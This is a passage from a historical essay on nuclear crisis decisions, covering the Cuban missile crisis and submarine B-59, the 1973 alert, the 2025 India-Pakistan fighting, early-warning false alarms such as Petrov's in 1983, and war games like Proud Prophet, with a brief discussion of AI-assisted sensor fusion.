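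No tape of the Oval Office meeting exists, and the account depends mainly on what Bundy and Rusk disclosed in the 1980s. The offer to remove missiles from Turkey may also have mattered less than it seems, because Kremlin minutes suggest that Khrushchev had already decided to settle for a promise not to invade Cuba when he learned of the offer. Kennedy still overruled most of his advisers, by leaving several of them out of the meeting.

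### Aboard submarine B-59

The most disputed decision of the crisis was made underwater. Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. Kennedy and his advisers discussed the Navy's plan to signal submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges, small explosives that do little damage. The American notice explaining these signals, published by the National Security Archive (2022), apparently never reached the submarine captains. A National Security Archive (2012) collection describes extreme heat and equipment breakdowns on board.

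On 27 October American ships and aircraft hunted one of the four submarines, B-59, until its batteries ran out and it had to surface at night. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Planes flew over at 20 to 30 metres with searchlights on, firing their cannon close to the boat. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four, Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

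Neither Ketov nor Vadim Orlov, the head of B-59's radio intercept unit, was on the tower, though Orlov's account made the story famous. Peace News compares the accounts of three officers from the submarine and finds that all of them place the order earlier, while the boat was still submerged. They say Savitsky had the torpedo prepared, changed his mind and then surfaced. The sources also conflict on who could authorise the torpedo's use. Peace News states that Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers, but in the National Security Archive's view, a captain who believed he was at war was free to use his weapons.

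Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, does not settle the matter. He was then the only living eyewitness to what happened on the tower. He said a commander blinded by searchlights could have dived by instinct and taken the firing for an attack, but presented this as hypothetical. After a couple of minutes, he said, "it became clear" that the plane was firing past the boat. He claimed no credit and avoided the subject of nuclear weapons. He also had a motive to play the incident down, because he regarded the press reports as part of a plot to disgrace the Soviet armed forces. The report the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 left out the incident.

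Savitsky probably ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, since several officers reported this. It is less certain that Arkhipov talked him out of it, and the testimony does not fully support the popular claim that one man saved the world. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov's judgement consisted of correctly recognising a signal, and he had time to do so only because someone was blocking the stairs.

### Testing two theories of good advice

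The psychologist Irving Janis used the Cuban missile crisis as his main example of a group that decided well. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) he defined groupthink as a way of thinking in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. Its symptoms include stereotyped views of the enemy, pressure on dissenters and the illusion that everybody agrees. His example of failure was the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, when Kennedy approved a hopeless invasion of Cuba by exiles. Many of the same people advised Kennedy 18 months later, so Janis concluded that better procedures explained the difference. In 1962 Kennedy sometimes stayed away so that people would speak freely, subgroups worked on rival plans, and his brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen challenged weak arguments.

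The tapes, which were not yet public when Janis wrote, support part of his explanation. The advisers were divided. On 19 October, Rusk had them form working groups to refine the blockade and air-strike plans, and Bundy and others changed sides during the week. Kennedy missed the discussions on the 19th because he was on a campaign trip and did not want reporters to notice anything unusual. His absence may have helped, but he did not stay away for that reason.

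The transcript of the Chiefs talking on their own shows something closer to groupthink. When LeMay challenged Shoup, who had asked Kennedy the hardest question of the morning, Shoup answered that he agreed "a hundred percent", and he may have meant it. But none of the Chiefs had argued to the president for the blockade, although Taylor had reservations about an invasion.

The political scientist Alexander George was more concerned with how a president organises advisers than with how well they get on. In a 1972 article he proposed multiple advocacy, a system in which advisers with different views argue before the president, who acts as a judge. He set three conditions: no side should have a large advantage in information, competence or influence; the president must take part; and there must be enough time for debate. He also wanted a "custodian", normally the national security adviser, to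 make sure that weak or missing positions got a hearing.

The week before the blockade fits this model fairly well, but 27 October fits it less well. The decisive discussion that day involved a small group from which Kennedy had excluded the vice president, the CIA director and Taylor. George's theory explains how Kennedy knew the arguments against a trade, since he had listened to them all day, but not why he made the trade anyway. A wider meeting might have produced a leak or better-organised opposition. Open debate seems to have improved the decision to blockade, but the final compromise depended on secrecy.

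### The alert of October 1973

Eleven years later, advisers raised the readiness of American nuclear forces while the president was largely absent. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Washington and Moscow arranged a ceasefire for 22 October, but Israeli troops kept advancing and surrounded an Egyptian army. Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, finds that Henry Kissinger had all but given Israel permission to keep advancing. Kissinger was both secretary of state and national security adviser, so the person George would have made custodian of the debate was also the most powerful advocate in it.

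At about 10 p.m. on 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that both countries send troops to enforce the ceasefire. If Washington refused, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Richard Nixon was overwhelmed by the Watergate scandal and had gone to bed, and his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, would not wake him. The vice president had resigned two weeks earlier. Kissinger met the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a few others. At 11:41 p.m. the chairman ordered forces worldwide to Defcon 3, the highest level of peacetime readiness. The group also drafted a reply to Brezhnev that went out in Nixon's name before he had seen it.

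Nixon gave a different account in his memoirs. The Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes his recollection of telling Haig that they needed action, "even the shock of a military alert". Burr finds that Nixon took no part in that evening's policy discussions. In *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2023), William Quandt, who was then on the National Security Council staff, also describes a decision made without Nixon's direct participation. Burr and Quandt's version is more convincing, because it agrees with Kissinger's account of trying to reach the president, and Nixon had an obvious reason to claim that he had been in charge.

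Kissinger's group misread a pause in the Soviet airlift to Egypt as a sign that the planes were about to carry troops. Nobody in the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, intended to intervene. To put pressure on Washington, Brezhnev himself had added the sentence about acting unilaterally to his letter. Some of the Americans suspected this. Burr quotes Quandt, who thought the letter was a bluff, as saying that "we wanted to teach him a lesson". Kissinger called the letter a bluff the next day but said years later that he had not seen it as one.

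The Soviet response probably mattered more than the alert. A Foreign Ministry official who attended the Politburo meeting described it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* (1993). Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, thought the Soviet Union should have answered mobilisation with mobilisation, and the defence minister wanted to call up at least 50,000 men. Others refused to risk a war with the United States. Brezhnev then asked whether they could simply not respond, because Nixon was "too nervous" and they should let him cool down. Most of his colleagues welcomed the idea. The decision was sensible but based on a false belief, since Nixon had been asleep. The official also attributed it mainly to practical constraints rather than good judgement, because the army was not ready to intervene and thousands of delegates were arriving in Moscow for a peace congress.

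Kissinger wanted the alert to send Moscow a signal, but he did not explain it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, learned of it from the radio and complained that the White House had phoned him almost hourly that night without mentioning it (*Record of a Conversation with A. Haig*, 1973). He told Moscow that Washington was trying to distract attention from Watergate and Israel's conduct (*Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, 1973). Dobrynin was hardly neutral, but his reaction shows how easily the other side can misinterpret a military signal that comes without a message. According to Kirkus Reviews, a book by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argues that the alert deterred nothing and might have escalated the crisis. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* reports a similar verdict on the Soviet side, "bad crisis management".

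Two smaller decisions in the same war were better. The morning after the alert, an intercepted message seemed to show that Soviet troops were heading for Cairo. Kissinger phoned Dobrynin, who told him they were a small group of ceasefire observers. The call worked because Kissinger doubted the report and was willing to ask his opponent. Earlier, on about 8 October, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted the security cabinet to consider a demonstrative nuclear explosion. According to Quandt, Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to let Israel's top nuclear specialist brief the cabinet, and the idea reportedly never came up again. Meir protected her judgement by cutting off advice, which neither Janis nor George would normally recommend.

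### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Events moved even faster when India and Pakistan fought in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Two weeks later, on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist camps. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, and both sides then sent drones across the border. Early on 10 May Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the division that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan retaliated within hours, and by that evening there was a ceasefire.

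India's leaders showed most of their restraint before the fighting, when they had time to choose targets and could say they had avoided military facilities. Once missiles were flying, there was little time to think. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. As a politician, he had reason to dramatise India's recklessness, but the flight times make the figure plausible. Nobody has shown that Pakistan prepared to use nuclear weapons. On 10 May its military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister soon denied that it had taken place. This may have been confusion or a warning to Washington.

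Outsiders had more influence than in the earlier cases. Vice President JD Vance said on 8 May that the war was "none of our business", but he phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a day later. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to officials on both sides, including Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Pakistan thanked him, but India insists there was no mediation and that the two armies' heads of operations agreed the ceasefire over their hotline at Pakistan's request. Both accounts could be partly true, since American pressure may have led to the Pakistani call.

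In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev each had to work out what the other could accept, with some help from the UN secretary-general. In the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, mediators did some of this work, and their calls gave both governments a reason to stop that did not look like surrender. They may well be too slow another time. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs, warned after the fighting that outsiders would have very little time to step in before a future crisis did serious damage. Neither country has opened its internal records, so nobody outside the two governments can say who, if anyone, argued for restraint.

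### How much was luck

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb, later attributed the outcome in Cuba to "plain dumb luck". He had lost the argument, so he was not a disinterested witness, but later evidence has strengthened his point. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that Soviet nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and that American intelligence never detected them. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion. Neither the Chiefs, who recommended an attack, nor Kennedy, who rejected it, knew its greatest danger. Martin Sherwin's history *Gambling with Armageddon* credits both luck and leadership.

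Judgement and luck are hard to separate in these cases. Kennedy could not control what happened on the stairway of the Soviet submarine B-59. But if he had bombed Cuba on 16 October, many more Soviet officers would have had to decide under fire whether to use nuclear weapons, and any one of them could have started a nuclear war. His restraint left fewer moments when avoiding nuclear war depended on luck, but the quarantine he chose created some of them by sending American destroyers after submarines armed with nuclear torpedoes.

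The few nuclear crises on record all ended without nuclear war, so historians cannot compare the habits of leaders who avoided one with those of leaders who did not. A reckless decision that happened to turn out well can look like firmness, as Kissinger's alert did to its defenders. The best-documented decisions of 1962 involved delay, doubt and empathy, but also secrecy and the exclusion of critics, and historians cannot tell from the outcome alone which of these helped.

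The surviving records also favour some people over others. Kennedy knew that he was being taped, while most of his advisers did not. Quandt notes that the evidence on 1973 is overwhelmingly American and Israeli, and that Kissinger's frequent dealings with Israel's ambassador often left no trace in American files. The Joint Chiefs' own discussions in 1962 survive mainly in notes made from the transcripts in 1976, before the originals were apparently destroyed. So LeMay's reputation as the man who wanted war rests heavily on a 45-minute recording that only Kennedy had chosen to make.

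## How people judged false alarms from warning systems

Officers who watch early-warning systems have minutes to judge an alarm, while Kennedy had days to think about the missiles in Cuba. But the officers get far more practice, because harmless alarms are routine. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by a Democratic and a Republican senator after two false alarms in June 1980, reports that American command posts held 3,703 routine conference calls about their warning sensors between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day. The posts held another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America.

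Those calls, known as missile display conferences, were the lowest of three levels. They linked duty officers at NORAD in Colorado, at the Pentagon, at a reserve command centre in Maryland, and at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If a threat seemed possible, officers convened a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and began steps to protect the forces. The highest level, a missile attack conference, added the president. Officers convened four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

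Only two of the four alarms came from faults in NORAD's computers. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and for a time one of them seemed able to reach the United States. On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call at four that morning. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) records that the radar indicated "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom thought the duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary at once. The officers considered it, but the call stayed at the lower level.

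### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count, and its computers automatically sent this picture to the other command posts. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a secret memo to President Jimmy Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was unreal, so they began the procedures for a real one. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, and officers there found contradictions within 60 seconds. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had no trace of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display.

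Brown told Carter that the threat assessment conference ruled the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's formal assessment at eight minutes. By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Brown was defending his department, but he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, so his version is probably more accurate.

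NORAD was testing software on its working computers when a simulated attack somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

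NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the funds. The Air Force now built a test centre away from the live system, at a cost of $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The centre came too late to prevent two repeats. Brown had assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made another such incident impossible. But according to the US Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980), test data entered the system as real data on 5 and 6 March 1980, and a general was overseeing the test both times.

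### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines, because his instructions required it on any indication of attack. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's next memo to Carter, records that SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first alarm. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

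Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had rejected the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts' screens showed different attacks. NORAD's display stayed clear throughout because its data arrived by another route. This helped NORAD's staff dismiss the alarm, but it also kept them from seeing what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

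The episode nevertheless lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which the senators describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also started launch preparations for the Pacific Command's flying command post. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

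The alarm probably reached the White House staff as well. Brzezinski told Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, who recounts it in his memoirs, that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then phoned again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The June date fits the early-morning hour better, and Odom wrote that he had monitored that night's call and found it "eerie".

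If Gates's account is right, Brzezinski was preparing to recommend retaliation based only on what he had heard by telephone, while duty officers who could see the sensor displays already thought the alarm was false.

Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that its lines were open. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was randomly replacing zeros with 2s. This explanation is not quite complete, because the Maryland centre's screen had briefly shown 9,000 missiles on 28 May, and Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again.

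The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find it. A software patch installed after the first alarm did not catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the call stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference this time. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. NORAD then removed the missile count from its test message and added a screen that showed outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

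### Petrov and the satellite alarm of September 1983

The false alarm of 26 September 1983 began in a Soviet satellite, unlike the American computer failures, in which the sensors were right and the error arose later in the system. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked alarms from Oko, a new system for watching American missile fields. Shortly after midnight, Oko reported one launch, then four more.

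Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellite viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its infrared sensor. But near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor, where it resembled the heat of a missile's exhaust.

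Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. The radars would detect a missile perhaps 15 minutes after the satellites, and by his own later accounts Petrov decided within minutes, before the radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. The computer may have passed the alarm to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled officers there phoning him for information. There is no good evidence that the alarm reached the Soviet leader.

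Many people treat the episode as proof that a human should check the machine, and Petrov's background supports them. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko, which had entered service before it was ready. He worked regular shifts in the bunker to keep up with how the system behaved. He therefore knew how a nuclear war would probably start and how the program itself went wrong, knowledge that the program lacked.

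The case for luck is also strong. Someone who knew less about the software could have been on duty that night, and if the clouds had produced 200 apparent launches, Petrov would have lost his main argument. At least three levels of command also stood between his bunker and a decision. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Russia Matters for *This Week in History* (2020) that standard procedure in the Russian system is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Chatham House's judgement that the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation" therefore looks too strong, although Forden and colleagues caution that the launch arrangements of the time are unclear. A confirmed alarm could still have raised Soviet readiness during a very tense autumn.

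The Soviet Union apparently relied on better sensors afterwards. In 1984 it began using a satellite over the Atlantic to view the same missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. Investigators examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat. His decision is good evidence that a person who knows a machine's weaknesses can judge its alarms well, but much weaker evidence about how well a duty officer with only the manual would judge them.

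### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar crew at Olenegorsk, near Norway, correctly detected a large rocket. American and Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident missile from an American submarine, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the crew.

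Petrov's reasoning from the number of missiles would not have helped the crew, because Russian planners had studied the possibility that a single missile, exploding at high altitude, would blind their radars before the main attack. The crew had to judge the rocket by its path, and most accounts agree that within minutes they could tell it was heading away from Russia, towards Spitsbergen.

Sources disagree about how far up the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket with his generals "from beginning to end". Theodore Postol, who had studied the 1983 alarm with Podvig, accepts in Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) that the military kept Yeltsin informed during the flight. Podvig thinks the alarm probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning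 forces, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Officials had motives to stage it, since the war in Chechnya had made Russia look weak and the early-warning forces were resisting a takeover by the missile forces. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believes the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the launch crews.

The best-known case of a president handling a missile warning may not have happened as Yeltsin described it. There is even less evidence for claims that his generals told him to launch. Postol's more useful point is that relations with the West were good in 1995, and that the same alarm during a confrontation would be far more dangerous.

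### Safeguards that cause failures

Brown concluded from the November 1979 alarm that the American system was fundamentally sound, because people had caught the error before it spread. The political scientist Scott Sagan was much less reassured. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he applied normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow had developed from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see, and where one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. A safeguard adds parts and connections, so it can cause a failure as well as prevent one.

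The 1980 alarm fits this well. NORAD sent filler messages to make sure a real warning would get through, and those messages carried the false warning. The conference meant to end the incident led to another aircraft taking off. Sagan also found an earlier case, from 28 October 1962. Operators were running a test tape of a missile launch on a New Jersey radar, newly turned towards Cuba to give extra warning, when a satellite came over the horizon. They reported that a missile was about to hit Florida, and NORAD could be sure the report was wrong only when no explosion followed.

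The Soviet and American systems could also affect each other. Reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own. An official could only hope that the Soviets had good safeguards too. Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Sagan's other complaint was that organisations learn badly from near misses, because it is easier to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician than the design. The repeats of March 1980 support him. But NORAD eventually separated its tests and redesigned its messages, and Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 but no longer triggered alerts. The theory is also hard to test because it predicts an eventual accident without giving a date, so decades without one do not refute it. The same alarms also show redundancy working, since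 the backup, the direct sensor feeds, exposed the error.

### How much an alarm should change a judgement

A backup's value depends largely on whether it can fail for the same reason as the system it checks. The arithmetic that follows uses illustrative numbers, since nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose the chance of an attack at any given moment is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. In ten million such moments there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so a single alarm implies about a 1 per cent chance of attack, even though the sensor seems almost perfect.

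Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. An alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as without one (0.99 divided by 0.001), so it multiplies the odds of attack by 990. A second alarm multiplies them by 990 again, but only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If the same fault caused both alarms, the second adds no evidence. If an independent sensor stays silent, the odds fall to about a hundredth of what they were.

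| Evidence | Chance of attack in calm times (1 in 100,000 before any alarm) | Chance of attack in a crisis (1 in 1,000 before any alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | about 1% | about 50% |
| Second, independent alarm | about 91% | about 99.9% |
| Second alarm from the same fault | still about 1% | still about 50% |
| One alarm, independent sensor silent | about 0.01% | about 1% |

Even slight dependence between two sensors makes a second alarm much weaker evidence of attack. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also sets off the second, two alarms in calm times imply about a 9 per cent chance of attack, compared with 91 per cent if the sensors' false alarms were independent.

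The bottom row of the table is closest to what happened in 1979 and 1980, when officers saw an alarming display but the sensors detected nothing. *False alarm, nuclear danger* says the most important function of the American satellites so far has been to assure leaders that nobody has launched. Petrov's five launches all came from one satellite, so they were closer to one alarm than to five. The crisis column gives the reasoning behind Postol's warning about 1995. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in 1979 to low tension. In a crisis, an officer seeing the same screen would have good reason to be less sceptical.

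AI that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data could help with this. Agahi notes that analysts may struggle to get through the growing volume of data quickly enough in a crisis, and a program can apply Bayes' rule without being affected by panic. But the calculation requires an estimate of how often the sources fail together, and nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to measure that. If one model processes both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in the model could make them agree. An intelligence summary could repeat the original warning in different words, and the program might count it as new evidence. The program and the officer could also each raise the estimate because of the crisis, which would count political tension twice.

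A single merged figure would hide all of this. Officers in 1979 and 1980 caught the errors because they could compare NORAD's processed picture with data that had not passed through the same computers. Showing a merged assessment beside the separate feeds would preserve that check if officers kept looking at the feeds, but experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that they would. Hart and Goldwater wanted the people who judge whether an attack is under way to stay separate from those who respond to it, and a similar argument applies against giving both groups the same model. At a minimum, an officer using such a tool on 3 June 1980 should have been able to find out that the 2,020 missiles shown at SAC and the 200 shown at the Pentagon came from the same faulty device.

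## War games and exercises played by officials and experts

Duty officers dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 before any president had to respond, and no leader since 1945 has had to decide how to answer a nuclear attack. War games let governments and researchers study that decision. In a political-military game, a control team writes a scenario and divides the players into teams representing governments, usually Blue for the United States and its allies and Red for the adversary. Over several rounds, each team discusses the situation and chooses a move, and the control team works out the consequences and gives everyone an updated situation. Afterwards the players explain their decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution told The Record that her games resemble a National Security Council meeting, with four to six people in roles such as head of state and finance minister.

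The RAND Corporation, a research institute that helped create American nuclear strategy, ran the first of these games in the 1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), its mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while its social scientists held back. The results of later games have also depended on who played.

War games train officials by letting them make mistakes without real consequences and discover which plans, documents and phone lines do not work. They also provide evidence of how people in or near power argue about a choice they have never faced in reality. These purposes can conflict. Staffs in a command-post exercise rehearse procedures, and they would have little to rehearse if nobody ordered a launch, so the planners script one. Players in a free-play game may refuse to launch, so only this kind of game provides much evidence about restraint.

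The scenario also determines much of a game before play begins, including who the aggressor is. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a recent expert game in which Russia enters a Baltic state and then uses a few nuclear weapons to stave off defeat, while North Korea secretly uses biological weapons and sets off a nuclear explosion as a threat. The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real* points out that Russian exercises generally start from the opposite premise, that NATO has invaded Russia. Each side practises responding to the other's aggression but gets little practice at noticing when its own moves look like preparations for an attack.

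### Ivy League, 1982

Ivy League, a worldwide command-post exercise, was held from 1 to 5 March 1982 alongside two drills on keeping a president and a government in place during a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* reconstructs it from declassified files. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former CIA director, played the vice president. In its *Memorandum for the President* (1982), the U.S. Department of Defense told Ronald Reagan that the exercise would be more realistic if White House staff took part from their actual locations. The stand-in National Security Council met in the Situation Room.

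The scenario is still classified, but officials described it to the Wall Street Journal within weeks. In their account, Soviet forces used chemical weapons against American troops and a nuclear weapon against a ship in the Atlantic. Rogers answered the chemical attack with tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The hotline to Moscow failed. On the fourth day the Soviet Union launched 5,000 megatons at the United States, killing Rogers in the White House, and Helms ordered retaliation under the SIOP, the American plan for nuclear war. According to one unsourced account, the players applauded.

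Helms's order is poor evidence of what a vice president would do, because the American response was planned in advance. In May 1981, ten months before the exercise began, the Joint Staff wrote that it would include a nuclear strike on North America and a simulated response under the SIOP.

After the exercise, John McMahon, the CIA's executive director, complained that as the war progressed nobody filtered the intelligence reports going to the exercise president, who was "inundated" with material that did not deserve his attention. Such filtering is now an obvious job for a language model. Another CIA official accompanied Richard Schweiker, the health secretary and one of the president's designated successors. Schweiker had trouble understanding the briefing on the war plan, even though he had served on armed services committees in Congress. The same official found it hard to believe that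 the command post had turned to discussing how to reconstitute Congress when both sides' bombers were three hours from their targets.

### Proud Prophet, 1983

Proud Prophet let its players decide much more. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had run games at RAND, suggested it to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger in November 1981 and later directed the control team. Play began on 13 June 1983, and several hundred people took part over 12 round-the-clock days spread across seven weeks. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the final American decisions through two stand-ins. Weinberger feared that people would play differently if they knew, or that Moscow would find out.

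The Pentagon has released the official report only with heavy deletions. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, therefore relies on two participants, Phillip Karber and Paul Bracken, and on the journalist William Langewiesche. In their telling, the game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn. Warsaw Pact armies then invaded, used chemical weapons on NATO air bases and began to break through. Weinberger ordered low-yield nuclear artillery fire, and the Soviet team responded in kind. Both sides moved on to larger weapons that wrecked ports and bridges across Europe, then to strategic weapons. The strategic weapons were aimed at military targets but also damaged cities. Both sides explained their actions over a hotline throughout, but neither believed the other. With Western Europe and Poland in ruins and the continental United States untouched,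 Weinberger ordered the last stage of NATO doctrine, a massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Bracken says half a billion people would have died in the first exchanges alone.

Weinberger and Vessey reached that outcome by following existing policy. Jones concludes that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, because the Soviet side did not accept a ceasefire after limited strikes as the Americans had assumed it would. But Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts played the Soviets, using Soviet plans as American experts understood them. The game is therefore better evidence about signalling than about Soviet doctrine, since one group of Americans misread another from the same government. According to the official report, signals that one side thinks are simple are "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game".

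Bracken also claims that the experience made the Reagan administration more careful, and that Weinberger and Vessey discarded launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive is cautious about this, noting that nobody knows whether Weinberger ever briefed Reagan on the game. Its account of the war plan also does not fit the claim well. The president gained a real option to launch under attack only later in the 1980s, and Weinberger insisted on limited strike options, which arrived late in the decade. If he had concluded that limited strikes do not stay limited, he might have been expected to lose interest in them, although he may have wanted them as an alternative to something worse.

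Games can also produce good warnings that officials may not act on. In the Sigma series, played from 1962 to 1967, successive groups found that bombing North Vietnam would lead to a quagmire. War on the Rocks finds little evidence that these warnings changed any major decision.

### What presidents have practised

Jimmy Carter was the first president to take part in a simulated nuclear attack. His national security staff had found the White House's emergency procedures "neglected, rusty, and out of date", and the Joint Chiefs set up a series of telephone drills called Ivory Item. On 6 October 1977 Carter joined a drill that simulated a Soviet attack with land-based missiles. The planners had chosen land-based missiles because they would take longer to arrive than submarine-launched ones, leaving time for a conversation.

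When President Carter took part in a drill, more than 20 people were on the line. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, later told the National Security Archive that Carter had never met most of them and asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. Carter also found the handbook of attack options too complicated and wanted a shorter checklist. His staff wrote that its designers had spent years guessing what a president would need "without a single clue from the President". After the drill, the staff simplified the handbook, and Brzezinski had the number of callers cut.

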